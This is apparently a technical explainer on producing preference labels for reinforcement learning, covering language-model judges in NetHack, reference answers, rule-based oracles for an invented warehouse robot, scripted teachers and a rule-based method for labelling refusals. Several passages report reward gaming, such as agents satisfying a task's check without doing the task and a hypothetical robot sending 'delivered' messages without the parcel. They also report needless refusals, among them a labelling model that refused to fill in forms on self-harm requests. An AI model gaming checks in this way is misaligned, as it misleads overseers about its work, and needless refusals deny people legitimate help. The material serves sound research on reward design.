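An agent trained only on the judge's reward reached a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both did better still. Other tasks gave a reward only when the agent reached the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents trained on that reward alone never succeeded, whereas agents trained only on the judge's reward made significant progress.

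The agent trained on Llama 2's preferences about text messages scored higher than the agent trained on the score itself. The score-trained agent hurried down the dungeon for the points and met monsters it was too weak to fight. Llama 2 preferred events that usually lead to progress, such as opening a door or finding a hidden passage, so its agent got credit long before it earned the points. That agent killed more monsters and lived longer. The score-trained agent killed its own pet in 99% of games, because killing the pet earns points, compared with 33% for the Llama 2 agent (with wide variation between runs).

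This is strong evidence that the labels were useful, but weaker evidence that they were accurate. The researchers judged the labels mainly by the agents trained with them, and they compared those agents with other reinforcement-learning agents rather than with good human players. One of Llama 2's published explanations mistakenly treats a message reporting a staircase up as a chance to descend. A set of half a million labels can contain many such errors without much harm if they are scattered. Performance barely suffered when the researchers cut the data to about 100,000 pairs by removing certain episodes, and it collapsed only when a few tens of thousands remained.

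### Model size, one sentence and a rewording

Klissarov and colleagues then changed the judge and its prompt. On the task of reaching the third level, labels from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 produced the most successful agents, followed by the 13-billion and 7-billion versions. The larger models had presumably retained more information about the game.

The standard prompt included one sentence advising the judge to prefer agents that maximise the score, "for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs". Without it, the judge had to infer what good play was. The resulting agents still scored well, but adding the sentence improved them significantly. The sentence included both the goal and some ways to reach it, so the experiment doesn't show which helped.

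Another experiment isolates the goal better. The researchers replaced the advice with three different instructions and compared each agent with one whose judge had received no advice:

| Instruction to the judge | Change in the matching measure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer agents that maximise their gold | 106% more gold | 64% to 157% |
| Prefer agents that go down the dungeon | 17% more descents | 9% to 26% |
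| Prefer agents that engage in combat | 150% more kills | 140% to 161% |

The labels followed the stated goal, even where a person might have added an exception. For example, the reward for combat rose when the agent attacked its own pet.

Changing only the wording had less predictable effects. A reworded prompt asked for the same judgment but told the model to comment on its uncertainty and called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions". The two prompts produced equally good agents when the aim was a high score. But when the aim was to find the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon, agents trained with the original prompt satisfied the task's check without doing the task, while agents trained with the reworded one learned to go down and look for her. A developer who rewords a prompt should therefore train a small agent on the new labels as well as repeat the accuracy test,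 particularly when the task defines success narrowly.

### Specialised is not the same as undocumented

*Motif* is evidence that language models can judge behaviour in specialised environments. NetHack is a highly specialised game, and Llama 2, a 2023 model, gave useful labels without being fine-tuned for it. But players have been writing about NetHack for decades, and Llama 2 could explain the game's objective, its difficulty and its rules about death before it saw any pairs. The result is much weaker evidence that a model could judge behaviour in a simulator that one company built last year and never described in public.

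Even good documentation helps only if the model has learned it. When the researchers asked FLAN-T5 XXL, an older Google model, what NetHack was, it answered that the game was a first-person shooter, and that one answer was enough to rule it out as a judge.

A judge can also know the standard game but not the version in use. Llama 2 favoured picking up armour and weapons, which is sound advice in NetHack, but in this version the agent had no action for using them. The judge had no way to know which actions were missing. Without the division by N(m)³, the agent got stuck in endless loops trying to do things it could not do. This discount limited the damage, but another sentence in the prompt might have supplied the missing information.

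A judge can still give useful preferences without fully knowing how an environment behaves. In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) asked language models to predict what an environment would show next. The models were right 65% of the time on simple web pages, 28% in the word game Wordle and never in the dungeon game NetHack. Yet preferences from language models produced working rewards in all three. A judge needs to recognise progress, which is easier than predicting what comes next.

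### Rules and reference answers

These researchers also used Wordle to test Llama 3 on unfamiliar rules. In Wordle, the player guesses a hidden word, and colours show which letters are right. The researchers changed what the colours mean to create Eldrow, a game no model could have read about. In ordinary Wordle, Llama 3's preferences almost exactly matched the value of each position under near-perfect play. In Eldrow, they matched it very poorly, but the match returned to its earlier level when the prompt included hints about the new rules.

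So a judge can apply rules it has never seen, at least if they fit in a few lines and differ from familiar rules in one respect. A state that is difficult to read or a long chain of consequences would be a harder test.

The researchers chose this repair after measuring perplexity, the exponential of a model's average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from five equally likely options. The Eldrow rules had a perplexity of 6.97 and the Wordle rules 5.06, and the researchers took the small gap as a sign that hints would be enough. This check is easy for anyone who can run the model's weights, but it has no general threshold, and values from different models or kinds of text are hard to compare. The quiz from the previous section tests the same thing more directly.

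For questions with a correct answer, the developer can give the judge that answer instead of the knowledge needed to work it out. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) studied this in *No Free Labels*, using 160 business and finance questions written by finance professionals. One question asks for a comparison of the cost, equity and consolidation methods of reporting one company's stake in another. The researchers compared judges with experts on 1,200 graded responses. Without a correct reference answer, the judges agreed closely with the experts only on questions that the judges could have answered themselves. Giving the judges reference answers written by experts largely solved this problem.

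This pattern is especially awkward for training because it doesn't show up in the judge's overall accuracy. A judge that can answer most of the test questions will have a respectable average, even though its labels on the rest may be close to useless. The policy probably needs correction most on those remaining questions.

A reference needs instructions to go with it. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested 11 fairly small judges on five sets of human preferences between answers, using GPT-4o's answers as references:

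| Prompt | Reference | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 72.3% |
| Basic | The judge's own answer | 73.3% |
| Basic | GPT-4o's answer | 74.0% |
| Detailed | None | 73.7% |
| Detailed, with instructions for using the reference | GPT-4o's answer | 79.1% |

Compared with the basic prompt and no reference, adding the reference gained 1.7 points, switching to the detailed prompt gained 1.4, and doing both gained 6.8. The detailed prompt included instructions to check facts and numbers against the reference and to mark down material that went beyond it. Using the judge's own answer as the reference helped little, which fits the finance study, since a judge that lacks a fact will leave it out of the reference it writes.

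When judges could see GPT-4o's answers, their accuracy rose from 61.7% to 74.9% on pairs designed to fool judges, but only from 74.6% to 76.7% on MT-Bench. Agreement between judges also rose, from 76.6% to 81.4%. Unlike in the experiment with edited guidelines, agreement and accuracy rose together, presumably because GPT-4o's answers contained knowledge that the judges lacked. Stronger judges, including GPT-4o itself, improved with good references written by people.

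References also improved training. Shi and colleagues had two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, label their own answers and then train on those labels with direct preference optimization. Models that labelled with references from DeepSeek-V3 scored an average of 5.3 points higher on AlpacaEval and 3.6 points higher on Arena-Hard, two tests of chat quality, than models that labelled without them.

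References are riskier in games and control tasks, where there may be many good ways to reach the goal. If a judge compares two runs with one expert run, it may prefer the one that looks more like the expert's, even if the other took a shorter route. A list of conditions that any good run must meet is safer than a single expert run.

### Turning hidden state into text

Rules don't help a judge that isn't shown what happened. *Motif* avoided most of this problem because NetHack describes events in English. In other environments, someone has to write a program that turns recorded state into sentences. For the two robot clips that differ only in torque, the program could print the average torque in each, and a judge told about the penalty could then compare them.

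Mohammadi's support-desk experiment gives the clearest measurement of how much supplying the missing context can help. The larger judge went from doing no better than guessing to a perfect score once it could read every step and had instructions to check each one. The record was already text, so the fix took almost no effort.

The developer who writes the descriptions decides what information the judge can use. If the program prints speed and torque but not temperature, the judge can't penalise overheating. Choosing what to include resembles writing a rule, although the developer doesn't have to decide how to weigh the facts against each other.

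Some developers give the judge raw data instead of descriptions. *LAPP* (Jian, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gave a language model trajectories of states and actions from simulated robots, along with a person's description of the behaviour wanted, and asked for preferences. A preference predictor learned from these labels while the robot trained. The method taught four-legged robots particular gaits and rhythms, and even backflips, which the researchers report could not be taught with standard rewards written by people or by language models. A judge can therefore sometimes work from raw numbers. But the numbers that describe a walking robot usually have familiar meanings, such as body height or joint angle, and a model can reason about those once it knows which column is which.

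The reward model must also have access to the information the judge used. Suppose a judge can read the agent's health and prefers the message "You flee" to "You attack" when health is low, which is 60% of cases, and the reverse in the other 40%. A reward model that reads only the messages will learn a score gap of 0.41 in favour of fleeing, and will apply it even when the agent is healthy. The agent will then learn to flee fights it should win, even though every label was correct.

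Klissarov and colleagues met this problem in their 2024 NetHack experiments. To replace the N(m) discount, they instructed the judge to avoid repetitive play and showed it pairs of sequences instead of single observations. This worked about as well as counting when the reward model also received the history, but poorly when it received only the current observation. Performance also collapsed when all the labels came from old recordings, probably because the policy kept changing and moved away from the recorded behaviour.

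### Letting the judge look things up

A developer who writes state into the prompt has to guess in advance which facts matter, but a judge with tools can search the log, query the simulator or run a calculation itself. Tools suit long records, such as the coding-agent runs in the benchmark by Peng and colleagues. They can also do arithmetic that the model might get wrong, such as adding up a robot's torques over several hundred time steps.

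Tools can supply missing state only if the judge has been told what to look for. Without the rule that a refund requires an eligibility check, it has no basis for searching for one. A judge can also misread the right records. The TactiNavi judge, for example, had the tool outputs and game data but still missed almost half of the wrong replies.

The test should therefore record which lookups the judge makes. If most of its errors occur when it hasn't retrieved the decisive fact, an instruction such as "check the player's inventory before you answer" may be enough. If it retrieves the fact and still gets the label wrong, more access won't help. A short program could replace a judge that makes the same lookup and comparison every time.

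### Fine-tuning on the environment

Fine-tuning takes the most work, but it can help when a judge interprets its input poorly. In the 2024 study, PaliGemma, a small vision-language model, judged pictures of a simulated robot arm that had to sweep an object into a goal. Agents trained on its preferences succeeded only 15% of the time. PaliGemma also had a perplexity of 16.03 on correct captions for the pictures, which suggested that it couldn't interpret them well.

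Klissarov and colleagues trained PaliGemma to produce captions like those written by GPT-4o. About 100 image-caption pairs were enough to significantly improve the agents' success. PaliGemma's scores on general tests of visual reasoning fell only slightly, and one rose. When they instead trained the same model to control the arm directly, it lost its earlier knowledge whenever it improved substantially at the task.

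The examples taught the judge to describe the scene, and its preferences came from what it had already learned, which probably explains why so few examples were enough. But the captions came from a stronger model that could already interpret the pictures, so a team with access to that model could have used it to produce the labels. In an environment that no model can describe, people would have to write the captions.

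Fine-tuning can also fix a judge that has the goal in its prompt but keeps giving the same label when the goal changes. Pitis and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on their samples with reversed preferences. It followed stated contexts better than GPT-4 Turbo and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, both on their own data and on data from other sources.

### Where more context stops helping

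Some states have no useful description. A log may contain hundreds of sensor readings whose importance depends on how they vary together, or the internal values of another neural network, which have no names. Printing them gives the judge more text but doesn't help it understand the state. If the engineers know which readings matter and how to compare them, a program can make the comparison exactly.

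Other knowledge exists only in people's heads. A plant operator may hear that a pump is about to fail without being able to explain how they can tell. Nobody can write that knowledge into a prompt, but the operator can still label examples. Pitis and colleagues found that 16 to 32 of a user's choices were enough to infer a profile that predicted the user's other preferences well. This is encouraging for tastes and priorities, but it is much less certain that a few dozen examples could convey how a pump behaves. The only remedy may be more labels from the operator.

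Long rulebooks can make a judge less accurate. Four or five criteria in one request were enough to lower the accuracy of the judges that Peng and colleagues tested, and a full rulebook may contain hundreds. The usual remedy is to show the judge only the few rules that apply to each case, but whatever selects those rules may miss an exception, which can reverse the label. A developer can find the source of the errors by running the same cases twice, once with the whole rulebook and once with only the rules that an expert picked out. If the judge improves on the second run, it needs better rule selection, but adding more text won't fix errors that remain when the judge already has the right rule.

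## Writing a rule-based oracle

Writing a rule-based oracle takes six steps:

1. List the facts that the environment records and the policy cannot alter.
2. Choose criteria that a fixed procedure can settle.
3. Choose the form of the rule, which can be a weighted sum, a strict priority order or a set of ranked verdicts.
4. Set margins for ties and conditions for abstention.
5. Test the rule for contradictions and gaps.
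6. Give the rule a version number and log every label.

The running example is an invented warehouse where a robot carries parcels from the shelves to a packing station. A developer wants a rule that compares short segments of the robot's work.

### Facts and criteria

For each fact, the developer should write down which device or program produces it, in what units, and what the log contains when a reading is missing. The source matters because the policy may control it. Suppose the robot sends a "parcel delivered" message and a scanner at the packing station also registers each parcel. The rule should count scans, because if it counts messages, the policy can learn to send them without bringing the parcel. For the same reason, impact sensors on the shelves are a better source for collisions than the robot's own reports.

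The list can include privileged state. A simulator holds the exact distance between the robot and every worker, even when the robot's camera shows none of them. The reward model still needs inputs that let it predict the label, as it did with the agent's health in the earlier example.

A program can check whether a robot "stays at least one metre from every person", but not whether it "drives considerately". To test whether a criterion is precise enough, the developer can have two programmers write the check separately and run both programs on the same 50 segments. Where the outputs differ, the wording is ambiguous. For example, one program might count a parcel that the robot drops and picks up again as two deliveries, or only one might count brushing a shelf at a centimetre per second as a collision. Some criteria fail this test however carefully they are worded, and a judge or a person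 should assess those instead.

### The form of the rule

Take two invented segments of equal length:

| | Deliveries | Collisions | Energy used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment A | 3 | 1 | 40 units |
| Segment B | 2 | 0 | 55 units |

A weighted sum gives each fact a price. With weights of 10 for a delivery, −5 for a collision and −0.1 for a unit of energy,

$$\text{score}(A) = 30 - 5 - 4 = 21, \qquad \text{score}(B) = 20 - 0 - 5.5 = 14.5$$

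and the rule prefers A. A strict priority order compares collisions first, looks at deliveries only if the collisions are equal, and looks at energy only if the deliveries are equal too. That rule prefers B, and it never reaches the deliveries.

The weighted sum can also rank B above A. If p is the penalty for a collision, A scores 26 − p and B still scores 14.5, so the order reverses once p is above 11.5. A team with a penalty of 11 and a team with a penalty of 12 would train on opposite labels for this pair, even though both would describe their rule as "deliver parcels and avoid collisions". Choosing the form of the rule and its weights therefore means choosing an objective, and the developer has to make that choice even when the logs are accurate.

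Strict priority is the extreme case of a weighted sum. If a segment can contain at most five deliveries and use at most 100 units of energy, everything except collisions can move the score by at most 60 points, so any collision penalty above 60 puts collisions first in every pair. A parked robot then beats segment A, because no number of deliveries makes up for a collision. Under the original weights, a parked robot that uses 5 units of energy scores −0.5 and loses to both segments. Which ranking is better depends on what the robot is likely to hit. Parking is reasonable if the robot might hit a person, but it gives up deliveries for little benefit if the robot would only scuff cardboard.

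Ranked verdicts work differently. The rule first puts each segment into a category and then compares categories. A first attempt for the warehouse might be:

- "good" for at least three deliveries
- "acceptable" for two deliveries without a collision
- "unsafe" for any collision

The rule contradicts itself by classifying segment A as both "good" and "unsafe". It also has no category for a segment with one delivery and no collision. The developer can fix both problems by requiring "good" segments to be free of collisions and adding a "poor" category for collision-free segments with fewer than two deliveries. B is then "acceptable" and A is "unsafe", so the rule ranks B above A.

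Verdicts suit a team that can name kinds of outcome but can't agree on numerical weights. The drawback is that the rule ignores every difference within a category. Here it treats one collision the same as five and ignores energy use. A weighted sum works better when the facts have monetary costs, such as the price of electricity and the fee for a late parcel.

### Ties and abstentions

A rule should return a tie when two segments have no measurable difference in quality, and abstain when the log lacks the data needed to apply the rule.

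If the warehouse's energy meter is accurate to within 2 units, two readings that differ by less than 4 units may reflect the same consumption, and the rule shouldn't prefer either segment on that basis. If the shelf sensors were offline for part of a segment, the rule should abstain, because a program that treats a missing collision count as zero will prefer segments in which the sensors failed.

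Margins in a priority order can produce cycles like the one among the three Hopper clips. The simplest way to prevent this is to round each measure into bands before comparing anything. Each segment then has a fixed place in the order, so no cycle is possible. The drawback is that the band edges are arbitrary. With bands of 10 units, readings of 39.9 and 40.1 fall in different bands and produce a firm preference. A margin on a single total score doesn't produce cycles, because if A beats B by more than the margin and B beats C by more than the margin, A must beat C by more than twice the margin.

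### Scripted teachers

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defines the simplest rules of this kind, a set of scripted teachers for comparing training methods on simulated robots. One teacher follows the reward function exactly, and each of the others imitates one way a human labeller departs from it.

Let r_t be the reward at step t, H the number of steps in a segment, and R_A and R_B the total rewards of segments A and B. As before, μ stands for the label. Suppose that both segments last ten steps, that A earns 10 points, all in its first step, and that B earns 6 points, all in its last. The teachers then label this invented pair as follows:

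| Teacher | Rule | Label for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | $\mu = 1$ if $R_A > R_B$, otherwise $\mu = 0$ | A |
| Equal | $\mu = \tfrac12$ if $\lvert R_A - R_B \rvert < \delta_{\text{equal}}$, otherwise exact | Tie, if the margin is 5 |
| Skip | No label if $\max(R_A, R_B) < \delta_{\text{skip}}$, otherwise exact | None, if the threshold is 12 |
| Myopic | Exact, but with $\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t$ in place of each total | B, by 6 to 3.87, if γ is 0.9 |
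| Mistake-making | Exact, then reversed with probability ε | A 90% of the time, if ε is 0.1 |
| Stochastic | A with probability $\text{sigmoid}(\beta(R_A - R_B))$ | A 98.2% of the time, if β is 1 |

The equal teacher declares a tie when two segments score within a set margin of each other. The skip teacher abstains when both segments are poor, as a person might when neither clip seems worth rewarding. The myopic teacher gives more weight to recent steps, like a person who mostly remembers the end of a clip. With γ at 0.9 and segments of 50 steps, which Lee and colleagues used for their walking tasks, the last seven steps carry just over half the weight, and the first step carries about 0.6% as much as the last.

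The teachers can also run as one program. It first checks whether to skip the pair, then whether to call a tie. If it does neither, it picks a winner and reverses the label with probability ε. Simulated mistakes therefore affect only firm preferences, not ties. Lee and colleagues changed one setting at a time to see the effect of each.

Rewards differ in scale between environments, so a margin of 5 may be huge in one and trivial in another. Lee and colleagues dealt with this by tying the margin to the agent's current performance:

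$$\delta = \frac{H}{T} \times R_{\text{avg}} \times 0.1$$

Here T is the length of an episode and R_avg is the policy's average total reward per episode. If episodes last 1,000 steps and the policy averages 400 points, a 50-step segment earns about 20 points and the margin is 2. When the policy improves to 800 points, the margin doubles to 4. The skip teacher can use the same quantity as its threshold, which then rises as the agent improves.

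Anyone who copies these formulas into a new environment should check three details. First, the exact teacher gives every exact tie to B. If most segments earn nothing, it will prefer the second segment in thousands of pairs where neither earned anything. A small positive margin for ties prevents this. Second, penalties can make rewards negative. If the skip threshold is zero, the program discards every pair in which both totals are negative, and if R_avg is negative, the adaptive margin is negative too and the program never calls a tie. Third, the stochastic teacher's noise depends on the units of the reward. Dividing all the rewards by ten lowers the probability of choosing A in the invented pair from 98.2% to 59.9%, although the behaviour is the same.

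Besides avoiding false precision, margins can make labels more useful. Lee and colleagues found this on the task of making a four-legged robot walk, where labels from the equal and skip teachers were more useful than labels from the exact teacher. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) identifies the mistake-making teacher as the most damaging of the set and notes that reversing just 10% of labels can severely reduce performance.

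The mistake-making teacher is a poor model of a faulty rule, though, because its errors are scattered, while a bug's are consistent. This difference affects which remedies work. Cheng and colleagues trained a reward model to tolerate bad labels by setting aside those that strongly contradicted its predictions and reversing the most extreme ones. Their method relies on the fact that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. A consistent bug is a general pattern, so the reward model would learn it early, the faulty labels would match its predictions, and the filter would keep them. The filter might even reverse some of the correct labels.

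A method's results with a scripted teacher also don't reliably predict its results with human labels. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) compared several training methods for control tasks on human labels and on labels from a scripted teacher that followed the task's reward perfectly. One method did much worse with the scripted labels, and the paper concludes that the two kinds of label are not interchangeable.

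### Labels from the source of the data

A developer who has trajectories from agents of known quality can label pairs without reading them. The rule prefers the trajectory from the better agent.

*O-MAPL* (2025) used this method to train teams of agents from stored recordings. Its tasks came from the strategy game StarCraft II, in which each agent controls one combat unit, and from MaMujoco, a multi-agent version of standard simulated robot tasks. Nobody had collected human preferences for such teams, so the researchers sampled pairs from recordings that already had quality grades, such as "poor", "medium" and "expert", and labelled each pair by grade. They used 2,000 pairs for each StarCraft task and 1,000 for each robot task.

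For StarCraft, they also collected labels from GPT-4o, with prompts that listed each unit's health, shields, position and other details. They could not extract comparable details from the MaMujoco states, so the robot tasks had only rule-based labels. In *MisoDICE*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025) assume access to a rule-based oracle for MaMujoco, but their stated reason is that language models lack the contextual understanding to give meaningful preferences there. The two explanations call for different fixes, because leaving state information out of the prompt is a different problem from using a model that can't interpret it. Both problems may be less general than these explanations suggest, because the LAPP project got useful labels by giving a language model the raw states of a simulated robot.

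Labels based on the source need almost no engineering, but they describe the agent rather than the trajectory. Suppose an expert team wins 80% of its games and a poor team wins 20%. In a random pair with one game from each, the expert wins and the poor team loses 64% of the time, and the reverse happens 4% of the time. When the outcomes differ, the label favours the winner in 94% of pairs. If the win rates are 60% and 40%, that share falls to 69%. Short segments make the problem worse, since a few seconds of an expert's game may look no better than anyone else's.

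The expert's harmless habits also cause problems. If the expert team always starts by moving left, every label favours moving left, and the reward model can't separate the habit from the skill.

The method also produces fewer labels than you would expect from the number of recordings. Bui and colleagues mixed 200 expert trajectories with 1,000 poor ones for their StarCraft experiments. Only 28% of random pairs from such a pool would contain one trajectory of each kind, and labelling by grade would leave the rest as ties. Sampling one trajectory from each grade avoids these ties. However, the rule cannot label behaviour that the policy produces during training, because a new trajectory has no grade. It therefore works only on stored data from agents that someone has already graded, presumably by a score that could itself have served as a scripted teacher.

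### Testing for contradictions and gaps

Before generating labels in bulk, the developer should run the rule on the same expert-labelled pairs that tested the judge. Several other checks need no expert:

- Swap the two segments. The label should swap too.
- Add a collision to one segment and leave everything else alone. That segment should never do better as a result.
- Run the rule on every pair within many random groups of three and look for cycles.
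- Delete one reading at a time. The rule should abstain whenever it needed the missing fact.
- Try values exactly on each threshold, where programmers often confuse "more than" with "at least".

If the facts can take only a few values, the developer can check every combination. When there are too many combinations to list, the developer can often use a constraint solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions or proves that none exist. Given the conditions for "good" and "unsafe" in the first warehouse rule, a solver would return an example that meets both, such as three deliveries and one collision. After the repair, it would prove that no such example exists.

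### Symbolic Preference Labeling

*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, October 2026) applied these checks to rules about text. Its method, Symbolic Preference Labeling, produces preference pairs that teach a chat model when to refuse a request. No environment records whether a request is dangerous, so a language model supplies the facts and a hand-written program applies the rules to them. This reverses the division of labour in PrefCLM, where language models wrote the programs.

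The language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, fills in ten attributes. Six describe the request:

- its topic, which is one of ten categories such as "benign", "self-harm" or "chemistry and biology"
- whether it has an explicit learning or research purpose
- whether it concerns a specific past event, era or person
- whether it is for a work of fiction
- whether it seeks a specific method
- whether it seeks step-by-step instructions

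The other four record whether the response is mainly a refusal, whether it gives substantive information, whether it includes caveats, and whether it points to resources such as a crisis line.

Eight rules then turn the attributes into a verdict. In the table below, a request is "framed" if it has a learning, historical or fictional purpose, and "operational" if it seeks a method or steps. A topic is sensitive unless it is "benign" or "out of scope", the category for borderline subjects such as gambling. A "full answer" gives substantive information and is not a refusal. The numbering skips R4, which the researchers removed.

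| Rule | Request | Response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Benign topic | Refusal | Unjustified refusal |
| R2 | Sensitive, framed, not operational | Refusal | Unjustified refusal |
| R3 | Sensitive, operational | Refusal | Justified refusal |
| R5 | Sensitive, operational | Full answer | Harmful compliance |
| R6 | Benign topic | Full answer | Helpful compliance |
| R7 | Sensitive, framed, not operational | Full answer | Helpful compliance |
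| R8 | Any | Neither a refusal nor substantive information | Partial compliance |
| R9 | Self-harm, unless framed and not operational | Refusal with resources | Justified refusal |

Each verdict has a fixed rank: 4 for helpful compliance, 3 for justified refusal, 2 for partial compliance, 1 for unjustified refusal and 0 for harmful compliance. The program prefers the response with the higher rank. It produces no label if the ranks are equal or if no rule applies to one of the responses.

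In one pair, the user asks for examples of boring and entertaining advertising by lawyers, based on a supplied passage. The first response discusses the contrast, and the second declines to analyse legal advertising. The model marks the topic as benign and only the second response as a refusal. R6 gives the first response a rank of 4 and R1 gives the second a rank of 1, so the program selects the first. A reviewer who disagrees can trace the disagreement to the topic, the refusal attribute, the rule or the ranking.

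The model fills in the request's attributes once, and the program reuses them for both responses. Otherwise, the model might read the same request as harmless beside one response and dangerous beside the other. Because the attributes are shared, helpful compliance and justified refusal, which require different kinds of request, never appear in the same pair, so their relative order doesn't affect any label. In effect, the ranking places answers above refusals for acceptable requests and refusals above answers for the others, with vague responses in between.

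### What the solver proved and what the rules leave out

The eight rules form 28 pairs. In three of those pairs, both rules give the same verdict, so an overlap does no harm. Lyu and Rahmani checked the other 25 with the solver Z3, which proved that the two rules in each pair can never both apply to the same combination of attributes. They also wrote the rules a second time as plain code, and the two versions agreed on all 5,120 combinations of the ten topics and nine yes-or-no attributes (10 × 2⁹).

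No rule applies to 476 of the combinations, or 9.3%. They fall into three groups:

| Topic | Uncovered combinations |
|---|---|
| Out of scope | 384 of 512 |
| Seven sensitive topics other than self-harm | 12 of 512 for each topic, 84 in all |
| Self-harm | 8 of 512 |

These counts don't show how often the program would abstain in practice, because some combinations are much more common than others. The 12 for each sensitive topic are a small number, but they cover every case where the model refuses or fully answers a request that is neither framed nor operational. "Why are some chemical reactions dangerous?" is probably such a request. Its topic counts as sensitive, it doesn't seek a method, and under the instructions to the model, general curiosity is not a learning purpose. If so, the program abstains whether the model answers the question or refuses it, even though people often want to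 correct a model because it refuses questions like this.

The program abstained on only 5 of the 481 pairs in the study. This understates how often the rules abstain in general, because the researchers had drawn the pairs from ones that an earlier run of the same rules could label. Another 11 pairs were ties, which left 465 labels. A helpful answer beat an unjustified refusal in 373 of them, a justified refusal beat harmful compliance in 90, and a partial answer beat an unjustified refusal in 2.

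A solver also can't find a distinction that the attributes leave out. Suppose a user requests instructions for something dangerous and the response offers safe and useful information instead. The response is substantive and not a refusal, so R5 classifies it as harmful compliance and ranks it below a bare refusal. The rules are consistent here, but most people would probably disagree with this ranking.

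### Versions and records

For each label, Lyu and Rahmani stored the identities of the two responses, their attributes, their verdicts, the rule behind each verdict, and the versions of the rules and the ranking. They also recorded every pair that produced no label, and why. A program used these records to reproduce all 465 labels and all 16 exclusions without running the language model again.

A language model may give different outputs for the same request, even with random sampling turned off, so the researchers stored each request's attributes. They filed them under a code computed from the exact text of the request and the whole configuration, including the instructions, the model version and the software versions. This prevents the program from accidentally reusing old attributes after the configuration changes.

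The warehouse team could keep the same kind of record with less work, since its facts come from sensors. Each entry would hold the deliveries, collisions and energy for both segments, along with the rule version, the label and the criterion that decided it. If the team later raises the collision penalty from 5 to 12, it can run the new rule on the stored facts, list every pair whose label changed, and have someone watch a sample of those segments before training on the new labels. Segments A and B would be one of the pairs on that list.

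### Reproducible labels can still be wrong

A deterministic program will repeat the same mistake every time if an attribute is wrong. To see how often the model's attributes were right, Lyu and Rahmani compared them with the most common answer among six human raters on 200 requests. They left out cases where the raters' top answers were tied.

| Attribute of the request | Agreement with raters | Kappa, model and raters | Kappa among raters |
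|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 78.6% | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Learning or research purpose | 78.5% | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Historical purpose | 96.9% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Fictional purpose | 100% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Specific method | 93.7% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Step-by-step instructions | 76.4% | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The last column uses Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, so it is only roughly comparable with the column beside it.

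The figure for topics probably understates the quality of the labels. The raters could choose from only four categories while the model had ten, and 30 of the 40 disagreements involved a category that the raters didn't have. Most of the rules depend only on whether a topic is benign or sensitive. On that question, the published counts show agreement on 173 of 187 requests, or 92.5%.

The errors on step-by-step instructions are more worrying because that attribute alone can reverse a label. The model marked 73 requests as seeking steps, and the raters disagreed on 43 of them. It never missed a request that the raters marked as seeking steps. When a student asks about a sensitive topic but seeks neither a method nor steps, a full answer ranks 4 and a refusal ranks 1, so the program prefers the answer. If the model wrongly marks the question as seeking steps, the answer drops to 0, the refusal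 rises to 3, and the label reverses. The error does no harm when the request seeks a method, because the request is then operational anyway. Lyu and Rahmani did not measure how many labels changed for this reason.

Some errors may improve the labels. The model found a learning or research purpose in 64 requests, and the raters disagreed on 36 of those. If the model finds such a purpose in the curious question about chemical reactions, the program prefers an answer to a refusal instead of abstaining, which is probably what the designers would want. But a team that later corrected the attribute would lose those labels and might not understand why. The raters' low agreement with one another suggests that the definition of a learning purpose should be improved before anyone blames the model for misapplying it.

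The model also failed to produce usable attributes for 8 of the 200 requests. All eight were among the 22 harmful requests about self-harm, and each time the model wrote a refusal or a message of support instead of filling in the form. Counting these failures as errors lowers the agreement figures by three to four points. The failure rate was 4% overall but 36% for those 22 requests, so a dataset built this way could lose many of its examples on a subject where a bad response can do serious harm.

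None of these figures covers the four response attributes, although every rule depends on at least one of them. If the model misclassifies a cautious answer as a refusal, the verdict changes just as it does when the model misclassifies the request. Lyu and Rahmani measured a lower rate of needless refusals after training on these labels, but that doesn't show that the attributes were correct either. A team that adopts the method should have people check a sample of both sets of attributes, starting with those that can reverse a label. After correcting the stored values, the team can recompute every label without calling the language model again.

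## Comparing the labels and the agents trained on them

A developer can compare a judge with a rule by how often their labels match a reference, and by how well agents perform after training on those labels. The two comparisons can produce different rankings because some labelling errors only slow training, while others teach the agent the wrong behaviour.

### What 70% accuracy costs

Suppose that a labeller reverses a share e of its labels at random. If correct labels would favour behaviour A over behaviour B in a share p of pairs, this labeller favours A in a share

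$$p' = p(1-e) + (1-p)e, \qquad \text{so} \qquad 2p' - 1 = (1-2e)(2p-1)$$

If A wins a fraction p of pairs, its lead over B is 2p − 1. Random labelling errors at rate e multiply that lead by 1 − 2e, which is 0.4 for a labeller with 70% accuracy (e = 0.3). If A wins 55% of pairs under correct labels, its lead is 10 percentage points. Under this labeller's labels, A wins only 52% of pairs, and its lead falls to 4 points.

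Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a lead 0.4 times as large takes 1/0.4², or 6.25, times as many labels. In this example, the lead equals two standard errors after about 400 labels if all are correct, or 2,500 if 70% are.

| Label accuracy | Share of the lead that remains | Labels needed for a near-even comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.6 times as many |
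| 80% | 0.6 | 2.8 times as many |
| 70% | 0.4 | 6.25 times as many |
| 60% | 0.2 | 25 times as many |

These multiples matter mainly for close comparisons. If A is better in every pair, about 21 labels at 70% accuracy are enough to put its lead two standard errors above zero.

Consistent errors have a different effect. Suppose that a collision determines the correct label in 30% of the warehouse pairs, and that the labeller gets all of those pairs wrong and the rest right. Its accuracy is again 70%. The robot learns to deliver parcels and save energy as strongly as it would from perfect labels, but it also learns to hit shelves. Collecting 6.25 times as many labels reinforces the bad behaviour along with the good.

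### A judge in place of a scripted teacher

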